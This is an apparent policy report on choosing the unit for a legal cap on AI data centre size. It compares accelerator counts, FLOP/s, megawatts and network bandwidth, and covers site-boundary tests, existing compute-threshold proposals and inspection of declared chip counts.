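# Choosing the metric for a cap on the size of AI facilities

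## What a facility size cap limits and the units it can use

A facility size cap is a legal limit on how large a single AI data centre may become. An AI data centre is one building, or several close together, full of computers that train AI models or run finished ones. Before drafters can choose a number for the cap, they have to choose one of four units: the number of AI chips, the total arithmetic those chips can do each second, electrical power in megawatts, or the capacity of the network that joins the chips.

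Whoever sets the cap also has to decide what happens when a site reaches it. The cap can be a ceiling, which no site may exceed, or a trigger, above which a site remains lawful but must be reported, licensed or monitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes one of each for training runs, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and compulsory approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total arithmetic a computer does, so both thresholds apply to a training run rather than a site. The size of a site is measured in FLOP/s, the rate at which its hardware can do that arithmetic. Even a small site can reach a very large total if it runs for long enough, so a size cap limits only how much computation anyone can finish in one place in a given period, such as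 a month or a year.

### Inside an AI computing site

The basic part of an AI facility is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kinds are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). One NVIDIA model, the H100, has become the usual standard for comparing accelerators.

One server holds eight H100s, two ordinary processors, memory and network cards. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a guide for customers, lists that server at 130 kg with a maximum draw of 10.2 kW, and recommends four servers to a rack, which would draw up to about 41 kW. Newer racks are denser. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a survey by a research group that tracks these sites, NVIDIA's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kW in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Racks in data centres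 that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kW.

Chips that share a job constantly exchange intermediate results over two networks. The scale-up network joins the chips within one server or rack. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* rates it at 900 gigabytes per second for each H100. That figure adds both directions together, so at eight bits to the byte it equals 3,600 gigabits per second in each direction. The scale-out network joins servers into a cluster. Each server has eight connections to it, one per chip, and each connection carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction. A chip can therefore move data to other chips in its server nine times as fast as to the rest of the cluster.

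The scale-out network is also bulky. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 640 switches and 24,576 cables for a cluster of 8,192 GPUs, and twice as many of each for 16,384 GPUs. These cables may be at most 50 metres long, so the racks have to stand close together.

Power from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both reaches the site through a substation, with diesel generators in reserve. Nearly all of this power turns into heat. In the densest racks, a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a water circuit. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

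### Why anyone would limit a single site

Developers train the most capable models by using large numbers of accelerators in a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained on a cluster of 25,000 A100s (the H100's predecessor) and Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Keeping a run at one site is simpler than spreading it over several, because each link between sites adds a possible point of failure.

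A cap on single sites therefore affects few operators, all of them large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" computing as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, partly because checks on much smaller activity would intrude on consumer hardware. An operator subject to a cap can still try to split a run across several locations, so a cap also needs a site boundary, a rule for which buildings and machines count as one facility.

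The other reason to limit size is practical, since inspectors can find a large site far more easily than they can learn what its owner does with it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify AI data centres in satellite images by looking for banks of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together. They often cannot tell who is using the chips, because rental deals between AI companies and cloud providers tend to be secret. Baker and colleagues likewise see "a large leap" between locating a data centre and determining its use.

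Finding AI facilities is still difficult, though. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Part of the gap is deliberate, since the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, but Epoch AI also expects to miss obscure sites and says its coverage is weak for those under 100 MW. Large sites can also be hard to identify from the outside, since Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of accelerators with no obvious external cooling fans.

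### What each unit measures

An accelerator count measures the number of devices. Total FLOP/s measures their maximum arithmetic rate, as listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Megawatts measure the power a site draws. Bandwidth measures how much data can move between chips each second, and it needs a note of which network the figure covers and whether it adds both directions together.

A chip has no single arithmetic speed. Most chips do more operations per second at lower precision, which means using fewer bits for each number, usually 16, 8 or 4. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16 bits and 3,958 trillion in 8 bits. Both ratings assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the work when enough of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI notes that most uses don't benefit from sparsity and halves the ratings, to about 990 trillion and 1,979 trillion. A rating of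 1,979 trillion FLOP/s can therefore be the 16-bit speed with sparsity or the 8-bit speed without it, and a drafter who copies it from a data sheet should check which.

US export controls deal with precision by building it into the unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

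TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed without sparsity, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the data-sheet speed in trillions of operations per second. For an H100 at 16 bits, the result is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is the same except for rounding, because the chip does twice as many operations at half the bit length. If the results differ between precisions, the highest is the chip's TPP. The rule's best-known number, a TPP of 4,800, is a threshold for export licences on individual chips and doesn't concern the size of a site.

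An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, but that capacity depends on the numerical precision used. A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, defines the unit as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,840. Epoch AI defines it as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The two definitions agree for an H100 but can differ for other chips. A chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits is one H100-equivalent under the treaty's definition and half of one under Epoch AI's. Two of the treaty's figures are also easy to confuse. Its threshold for a chip cluster that needs oversight is sixteen H100s, or 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, which has the same digits as the TPP of a single H100 because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length, here also sixteen.

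A power figure needs a similar label. IT power feeds the computing equipment (servers, switches and storage), while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For NVIDIA's GB200 systems at peak load, Epoch AI calculates that the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs, all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. The facility therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as the GPUs. At these ratios, a facility with a capacity of 100 MW has about 71 MW of IT power, of which about 41 MW reaches the GPUs. Epoch AI also reports that average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

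### One site in four units

Take a site with 10,000 H100s. That means 1,250 servers, in a little over 300 racks at four to a rack.

| Metric | Measures directly | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Objects | 10,000 |
| Total FLOP/s | Rated arithmetic | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ at 16 bits, or 2.0 × 10¹⁹ at 8 bits; a summed TPP of 158.4 million |
| Megawatts | Energy per second | About 14 MW of IT power; about 17 to 20 MW of facility power |
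| Bandwidth | Data movement | 4 petabits per second scale-out; 36 scale-up (each direction) |

The figure in the arithmetic row could have been larger. NVIDIA advertises the eight-chip server at 32 thousand trillion FLOP/s, a figure for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, and 1,250 of those servers total 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Three people could therefore describe the same hardware with numbers that differ by up to a factor of four, each supported by a data sheet.

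A round figure for the power of such a site is 10 MW, or one kilowatt per chip, which is the right order of magnitude but too low for a legal text. The chips alone, at 700 watts each, need 7 MW, and the servers at their rated maximum need 12.75 MW. In NVIDIA's reference design, the switches, storage and management machines add about 11% to the servers' draw, which brings IT power to roughly 14.2 MW. Epoch AI by default assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for others, which gives the range of 17 to 20 MW. As a cross-check, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to a separate dataset of GPU clusters, multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for other hardware and then by a cooling factor, for which it cites a 2023 average of 1.14 at specialised AI sites. The result is 14.5 MW for the facility, lower mainly because it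 assumes less power for cooling. A 10 MW cap would allow about 7,000 H100s if it applied to IT power, and between 5,000 and 6,000 if it applied to facility power, based on the 17 to 20 MW estimate.

Real workloads never reach the data-sheet maximum. Utilisation is achieved performance divided by rated performance, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% in their cost estimates. At that utilisation, in 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s would pass the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours, 1,000 would take a little over three weeks, and 16 would take four years. The largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities is 16 H100-equivalents, and these times make that very low limit easier to understand.

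### Three tests and a condition

A drafter can ask three questions about each metric. How easily can an operator stay under the limit while gaining the capability the cap was meant to prevent? When a new generation of chips arrives, will the same figure permit far more than its drafters intended? How easily can an inspector check the metric, with what access and what margin of error? Ease of checking depends partly on what else is at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that AI data centres hold no other computing, because a reading of the whole building's power would be useless as a check if other power-hungry work went on inside.

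A metric that meets all three criteria must also track the capability that the cap is meant to limit, which varies with the cap's purpose. If the aim is to prevent a very large training run, the links between servers matter a good deal, because they affect how closely thousands of chips can work together. Those links matter less for limiting how many copies of a finished model run at once, since separate copies can work with little contact.

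Which sites rank as the biggest already depends on the unit. In Epoch AI's listing from late 2026, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power and a computing capacity of 818,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power (946 MW) but more computing capacity (1,112,000 H100-equivalents). A cap of 1,000 MW of IT power would forbid New Carlisle and allow Colossus 2, while a cap of one million H100-equivalents would do the opposite.

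## Setting the aim, the ceiling and the boundary of a site

A cap on the size of AI sites can serve different aims. A government may want to limit the largest training run that anyone can complete at one site. It may want to limit all AI work, including inference (running finished models). Or it may only want every large site to stay visible to inspectors. Drafters should choose the aim before they compare metrics, because a metric that suits one aim can be nearly useless for another.

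### Which aim needs which metric

The natural quantity for limiting training runs is the total FLOP that go into a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives several reasons for regulating it in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the institute's agreement by Scher and colleagues. Training compute correlates reasonably well with what a model can do and with what the run costs. Developers can estimate it beforehand, and outsiders can verify it by monitoring the chips. MIRI expects the correlation with capability to hold best when algorithms aren't improving much, and its agreement would restrict research on them. A government that caps size without such restrictions should expect the same site to produce better models every year.

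A site cap with this aim should therefore count FLOP/s and also take account of the network between the servers.

Limiting training alone may miss much of what makes a system capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that frontier AI laws largely assume that progress comes from larger runs of pretraining, the main early stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Companies have meanwhile turned to inference-time reasoning, where a finished model does more computation on each question. Training and inference have also become harder to separate. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, developers use inference chips to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The H20 is an NVIDIA chip optimised for inference, and it was mostly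 exempt from US export controls when IFP wrote about it. A rule that covers only training hardware could overlook a site full of such chips.

If the cap is meant to cover all this work, the network matters much less and total FLOP/s is the obvious unit. But ten sites at the per-site ceiling do ten times the work of one, so the government also needs to limit the total across sites.

For visibility, the metric should be one that an outsider can estimate, which favours megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before detection fails. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they put at about 10 MW, a site needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 it fits into a 12-metre container. They cite a classifier of satellite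 images by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below that. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also don't rule out that operators who actively conceal a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A low ceiling is counterproductive for a government that mainly wants visibility, because it would push operators from a few conspicuous sites into many inconspicuous ones. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed US–China deal called Plan A, put about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. That concentration helps inspectors, and Scher and colleagues would increase it by moving chips into monitored facilities. Such a government should set a threshold above which sites must be declared, but no maximum size.

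### From a training limit to a site ceiling

When the aim is to limit training runs, a ceiling on speed follows from a short formula:

C = N × P × u × t

C is the total compute of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips, P the rated FLOP/s of one chip, u the utilisation and t the length of the run in seconds. N × P is the rated speed of the whole site.

A site rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s that runs at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) completes 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 990 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the H100's 16-bit rating without sparsity, the site needs about 101,000 H100s. If the developer trains in 8 bits at the same utilisation, those chips do twice as many operations and the total rises to 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ceiling and the training limit behind it therefore both need a stated precision.

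A drafter works in the other direction, from a training limit to a site speed, so the formula becomes N × P = C / (u × t). Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so the drafter has to set the training limit, C, by judgement. There is better evidence for t, the length of a training run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs are getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions.

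The table applies the formula to three training limits from existing proposals, at 40% utilisation and with H100s at 16 bits.

| Limit on one training run | Site ceiling if runs last 100 days | Site ceiling if runs last a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 290 H100s) | 7.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (about 80) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 2,900 H100s) | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 800) |
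| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 290,000 H100s) | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 80,000) |

It is safer to assume that a training run lasts a year. If the ceiling on speed were based on 100-day runs, a developer could train for a year and use almost four times the intended compute. Engineers can also raise utilisation, so the drafter should assume the highest figure that anyone is likely to reach, which gives a lower ceiling than the average would.

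Even a cautious ceiling covers only one site. Developers already train some models on several clusters at once, and Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples.

### Two proposals with a ceiling in FLOP/s

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set compute thresholds, and only two of those include a hard limit on speed, measured in FLOP/s.

The higher limit comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), proposes ceilings of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate of computation. Developers would have to report the compute of models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

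The 10²⁰ FLOP/s ceiling applies to each AI system rather than to a whole site. In the essay's *Appendixes*, Aguirre defines the rate as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, that is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. A site of 10²¹ FLOP/s could therefore comply by running ten separate systems at 10²⁰ each, so applying the figure to a whole site would make it stricter than Aguirre's proposal. The 10¹⁸ trigger is closer to a rule about facilities. Chips in a "high-speed-interconnected cluster" of that speed would need regular permission to keep computing, granted by a remote "governor", an authority that receives data on their use.

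Aguirre calls total compute a very imperfect proxy for capability, but says it can serve as a hard backstop because officials can measure and verify it. In the chapter, he notes only two things about the choice of 10²⁷ FLOP: no developer had yet used that much, and a better understanding of scaling might justify another number. He does not derive 10²⁰ FLOP/s separately.

It also does not state a precision. A note equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100s or 100 of its later B200s. The H100 figure fits the chip's 16-bit rating. The B200 figure treats that chip as ten times as fast as an H100, but NVIDIA rates it only a little over twice as fast at 16 bits, so the comparison seems to mix precisions. The ceiling allows about 101,000 H100s if the drafter counts at 16 bits and about half as many at 8 bits.

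*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) is a plan to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten list its ceilings as 10²⁷ FLOP for training, the same as Aguirre's, and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for speed, a tenth of Aguirre's. Licensing begins at 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti heads, proposes the same two licensing triggers in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The 10¹⁷ FLOP/s trigger applies to cloud providers and data centres, so it is a rule about facilities. It is meant to prevent large-scale computing power from being used for unregulated AI development, and licensees would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The brief doesn't specify a numerical precision for its trigger, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify one for the ceiling.

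Each speed limit has a matching limit on training FLOP, and the formula gives the time a site running at the speed limit would need to reach the training limit.

| Proposal and kind of limit | Speed | H100s at 16 bits | Matching training limit | Time to reach it at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, ceiling | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, ceiling | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years |
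| Aguirre, trigger | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, trigger | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 years |

At full rated speed, the times would be 116 days and 3.2 years.

Aguirre's two ceilings are fairly consistent with each other. A developer who used all of the permitted speed for one training run would reach the training limit in about nine and a half months, within the year that Epoch AI treats as the practical maximum for a run. The final run could be shorter, because Aguirre also counts data preparation and fine-tuning toward the limit. For a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger one, the total also includes the larger model's training.

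Under *A Narrow Path*, nearly all of the constraint on a single site comes from the speed ceiling. In a year, a site at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of the training limit, so a developer would need about eight such sites to reach the limit within a year. That slack could be useful because it would give inspectors years instead of months to notice an operator trying to break the training limit at a single site.

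The lower ceiling is also close to the size below which satellite detection starts to fail, about 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would have a fair chance of spotting a site well above the ceiling from space. An unlicensed site just above the 10¹⁷ trigger could fit into a shipping container, so they would have almost no chance of spotting it that way and would have to rely on sales records and chip tracking.

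Both ceilings are far below the size of today's largest sites. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 in Memphis reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, the month Aguirre's chapter appeared. By the end of May 2026, more than 20 sites had passed 100,000, measured by 8-bit performance. A law setting either ceiling would have to specify whether existing sites must switch off chips or only stop growing.

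### Where one site ends

An operator who has reached the ceiling can build a second building next door, register it under another company's name and connect the two by cable. The site boundary determines whether the buildings count together, and drafters can define it by land, by ownership or control, or by network connection.

In a hypothetical case, three separate companies each hold a data hall with 8 MW of IT power. The halls stand on neighbouring plots and are connected by optical fibre. At roughly 1.4 kW of IT power per H100, each hall has room for about 5,600 H100s, with a rated speed of 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Together the halls hold about 16,900 H100s and reach 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A site ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would therefore allow each hall by itself but not all three counted as one site.

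**Adjoining land.** If the law adds up everything on adjoining plots, the halls form one site of 24 MW. The main advantage of this test is that inspectors can check it with a land register and a satellite image. If the plots lie in a row, the outer two don't touch, so the law has to say that a chain of neighbours counts as one site. It should also set a distance within which plots count as adjoining, or the companies could escape the rule by selling a narrow strip between the halls to somebody else.

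The proximity test wrongly groups neighbours that have nothing to do with each other. Three competitors in one business park would share a single ceiling, and whichever built last would have to stop. The test also misses halls that are farther apart. If the third company had built five kilometres away, its hall would count separately even if it did the same work over the same fibre.

**Common ownership or control.** Under a test of ownership alone, the halls count as three sites because each belongs to a different company. This test is the cheapest to evade, since setting up a company costs almost nothing compared with building a data hall. Adding control makes the test harder to evade, because the halls then count as one site if the three companies have the same parent, or if one AI developer rents all of them and decides what runs there.

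Drafters have to say whether control means owning a site or using it, because owners and users are often different companies. In Epoch AI's list, for instance, Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. Inspectors need access to leases and contracts to establish who uses a hall.

The test includes far too much if the law sets no limit on distance. More than a dozen Google sites, from Oregon to Ohio, would count as one facility. A test based on the owner would also combine halls that one landlord rents to rival developers. It would miss companies that cooperate on one training run but share no parent or customer.

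**Network link.** If any network link counts, the fibre makes the three halls one site. For limiting training runs, this test comes closest to measuring what matters, which is whether the chips can work on the same job. But nearly every data centre has a fibre connection to the internet, so counting every link would make most of the world's data centres a single site. The law therefore needs to set a minimum capacity for the links that count.

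At 400 gigabits per second for each chip, the scale-out connections in one hall total about 2.3 petabits per second in each direction. A single 400-gigabit link to the next hall has less than a five-thousandth of that capacity. The minimum should lie between the two, but it is hard to say where because new training methods keep reducing the capacity developers need.

A network test wrongly includes halls that use a fast link only for backups. It misses halls whose operators unplug the link before an inspection, and unused fibre already in the ground. It misses much more if the aim is to limit inference, because three halls can run thousands of copies of one model with no link between them.

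A workable rule could treat halls within a set distance of each other as one site unless their operators proved that the halls were under separate control and had no link above the stated capacity. In the invented case, a fast enough fibre link would make the halls one site whatever the company registers showed. Halls farther apart would count together only if they had both a common controller and a fast link. This rule suits a limit on training runs, but for a limit on inference, common control alone should be enough to count halls together.

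The choice of test can matter at a much larger scale. Epoch AI lists two sites in Abilene separately. The Stargate site is expected to have one million H100-equivalents by November 2026, and an expansion that Microsoft owns and uses is expected to have 1.5 million a year later. They are two facilities under an ownership test but could be one, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, under a land test with a generous distance.

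The boundary matters less when the threshold is low. Singapore's proposed Digital Infrastructure Bill has two licensing triggers, both measured in IT power. Southeast Asia Infrastructure, a trade publication, reports that commercial data centres of 10 MW or more would need a licence that carries security and resilience duties. One 8 MW hall would fall below that trigger, but three counted together would exceed it. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes licensing for energy efficiency from 3 MW, so each hall would need that licence whichever boundary test the law used. Drafters of a ceiling can't lower the threshold as easily, because doing so would ban more sites rather than just require more licences.

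## Capping the number of accelerators

Once the law has defined which buildings form one site, the simplest limit to set is on the number of accelerators in them. Accelerators are physical objects that an inspector can see, and anyone can understand a cap of 10,000 chips without knowing the chips' technical specifications.

Accelerator counts are already used to describe the size of AI facilities publicly. Japan's government and several companies are launching a national AI site, which NVIDIA describes as having 27,500 of its Rubin GPUs, the generation that followed Blackwell. That count is not a regulatory limit or threshold, and it is a poor measure of capacity. By NVIDIA's ratings, the site would match about 111,000 H100s at 16 bits and 243,000 at 8 bits.

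### What the law has to define

A cap on the number of accelerators needs a definition of "accelerator". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests naming certain chips as AI chips and leaving out the rest, as US export controls do. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, but they leave the question of whether such chips are harmless to later research.

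A definition based on a physical feature can go out of date quickly. Many leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, but a test for HBM would miss the Groq 3 and the Rubin CPX. The Groq 3, an inference chip that NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin, keeps its data in memory built into the processor, according to StorageReview. The Rubin CPX, which NVIDIA (2025) announced as a new class of GPU, uses cheaper graphics memory but still has a rating of 30,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4-bit precision.

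A performance floor is harder to design around, but it leaves weaker chips uncounted. If the law counted only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, the figure from the US export rules, an operator could install any number of chips just below the floor. Each would have about 30% of an H100's performance, so about 33,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s without using any of the quota.

The law should also list the covered models by name, so that operators and inspectors don't have to argue over data sheets. Models from the five makers in Epoch AI's ownership data (NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon) would be a reasonable start, though that list would omit Cerebras, a US company that makes very large AI processors. New models also appear often. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of a conference speech, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises a new architecture every year. The law therefore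 needs a default for unlisted models, and the safer one is to count any chip above the floor until the regulator decides otherwise.

A limit on training could leave out a chip like the Groq 3, whose design suits only inference. A limit on all AI work would have to include it, but counting each chip as a full accelerator gives odd results. StorageReview lists 256 Groq chips to a rack, with 500 megabytes of memory each. The rack would count as 256 accelerators toward the cap, even though its chips together hold 128 gigabytes, less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU.

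A cap on accelerators also has to account for chips that aren't running. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that weeks or months can pass between the delivery of hardware and the start of a cluster's operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between NVIDIA's recording a sale and the chips going live. A fast-growing site can therefore have thousands of accelerators in crates. If the law counted only chips in use, an operator could run 10,000, store another 10,000 next door, and install them after the inspectors had left.

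The simplest rule is to count every accelerator inside the site boundary, whether or not it has power. That rule needs two exceptions. The first is for spares, because chips fail. An operator could keep some, perhaps a few per cent of the ceiling, in a store that inspectors have sealed. The second is for upgrades, when an operator will have both old and new chips on site for a while. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues offers a model for that period, since it allows hardware to stay switched off while inspectors continuously verify that it isn't running. The ceiling should apply every day, because an annual average would let an operator exceed it for months.

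### Fewer and stronger chips

Even with careful definitions, a count treats weak and strong accelerators as equal. The table compares five models by their 8-bit ratings without sparsity. The Rubin figure comes from NVIDIA's product page, the TPUv7 figure from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and the others from Epoch AI's documentation on chip users.

| Accelerator | Maker | Rated speed at 8 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in 10,000 chips |
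|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 1,299 | 0.66 | 6,600 |
| H100 | NVIDIA | 1,979 | 1 | 10,000 |
| TPUv7 | Google | about 4,600 | 2.3 | 23,000 |
| GB200 (each GPU) | NVIDIA | about 5,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| Rubin | NVIDIA | 17,500 | 8.8 | 88,000 |

A cap of 10,000 chips allows more than 13 times as much rated computing power with Rubin as with Trainium2. Numerical precision matters here too, because at 16 bits a Rubin equals only about four H100s. Rated speed can also mislead. Epoch AI gives this caution in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) about Huawei, which by that measure has overtaken NVIDIA as China's main source of AI computing power.

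Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with the computing capacity of 470,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. A cap of 100,000 accelerators would force Amazon to remove about 600,000 of its chips. Yet a competitor could fill a new site with 100,000 Rubins, which would have almost twice the capacity that Amazon's campus had before the cut.

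Operators can exploit this without cheating, because buying the strongest available chip is ordinary business. A cap on the number of chips gives them another reason to do it. NVIDIA projects that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 to train a very large model in one month. The projection covers one type of model and comes from the seller, but the ratings in the table imply a similar ratio of 3.5. Later generations will widen the gap, so a fixed count permits more computing each time operators replace their chips.

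### Dies, packages and wafers

Chip makers can also change what counts as one accelerator. They print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cut it into pieces called dies. They then mount one or more dies on a base, usually with memory beside them, and sell the result as a package. Most people use "GPU" to mean a package. For the H100, counting packages gives the same total as counting processor dies, because each package has one processor die.

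A Rubin package has two large processor dies. It also has two smaller dies for input and output and eight stacks of memory, according to *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. That makes twelve pieces of silicon, and NVIDIA's product page lists twelve "chips" for one Rubin GPU. The same page lists 1,296 chips for a rack of 72 GPUs, including processors, memory and networking parts. A law that limits "chips" without defining the word could therefore apply to 72 objects in that rack or to 1,296.

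NVIDIA itself has changed how it counts accelerators. In March 2025, NVIDIA (2025) called its rack Vera Rubin NVL144 because the rack's 72 packages contain 144 processor dies, and it was still using that name in September. The product page now calls the rack Vera Rubin NVL72. The 4-bit inference rating is 3.6 million trillion FLOP/s under both names. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, NVIDIA went back to counting packages because names based on dies differed too much from its earlier ones.

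NVIDIA also renamed the rack for the next model, Rubin Ultra, which has four processor dies in each package. The rack was originally called the NVL576, for its 144 packages of four dies each, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. Tom's Hardware uses the newer name, NVL144.

| Rack | Packages | Processor dies | Name in 2025 | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 72 | 144 | NVL144 | NVL72 |
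| Rubin Ultra | 144 | 576 | NVL576 | NVL144 |

"NVL144" has thus meant two different racks, one with four times as many processor dies as the other. A law written in 2025 that limited a site to 10,000 GPUs "as counted by the manufacturer" would have allowed 69 Vera Rubin racks under the old name and 138 under the new one, even though neither the law nor the hardware had changed.

The choice of unit can distort sales figures as well. At the March 2025 event, NVIDIA compared 1.3 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) with 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs, both for the four largest US cloud companies. NVIDIA counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs, according to a note on the slide, so the number of packages rose only from 1.3 million to 1.8 million.

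Changes in chip design can undermine a cap on either packages or dies. If the law counts packages, a maker can put more silicon in each one. NVIDIA's 2025 slides rate Rubin Ultra at twice the 4-bit speed of Rubin, with twice as many processor dies, so a package count would let an operator double a site's capacity by replacing Rubin with Rubin Ultra. A die count would remove that gain, but it would treat some very different chips as equivalent. Patel and colleagues point out that AMD's MI300X has eight small processor dies in one package. One MI300X would therefore count the same as four Rubins, although Rubin is newer and much faster.

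Cerebras, an extreme case, makes each processor from almost a whole wafer, so a processor with as much silicon as dozens of ordinary large dies would count as one package and one die. The law could count silicon area for such products, but an inspector would have to take the machine apart to measure it or else trust the maker's drawings.

The package is the better unit for inspection because it is the part a technician installs or removes. In its list of covered models, the regulator can then specify how many units each package counts as, for instance two for Rubin and four for Rubin Ultra. But once the regulator assigns such weights, it has little reason to base them on dies when it could use performance, as TPP does. The rule would then limit total FLOP/s, calculated partly from the number of packages.

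### Checking the count

A count is much better suited to inspection than to measuring capability. Inspectors need access to the halls and to some business records, but not to anyone's code, training data or models. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, seven a registry of chip locations, six challenge inspections and five tamper-proof cameras.

The operator first submits a declaration listing every covered accelerator by model, serial number, server and status (running, spare or awaiting installation). The regulator needs only the power to demand this list. However, an operator could leave out a single server or an entire hall, and the regulator could not detect the omission from the declaration alone.

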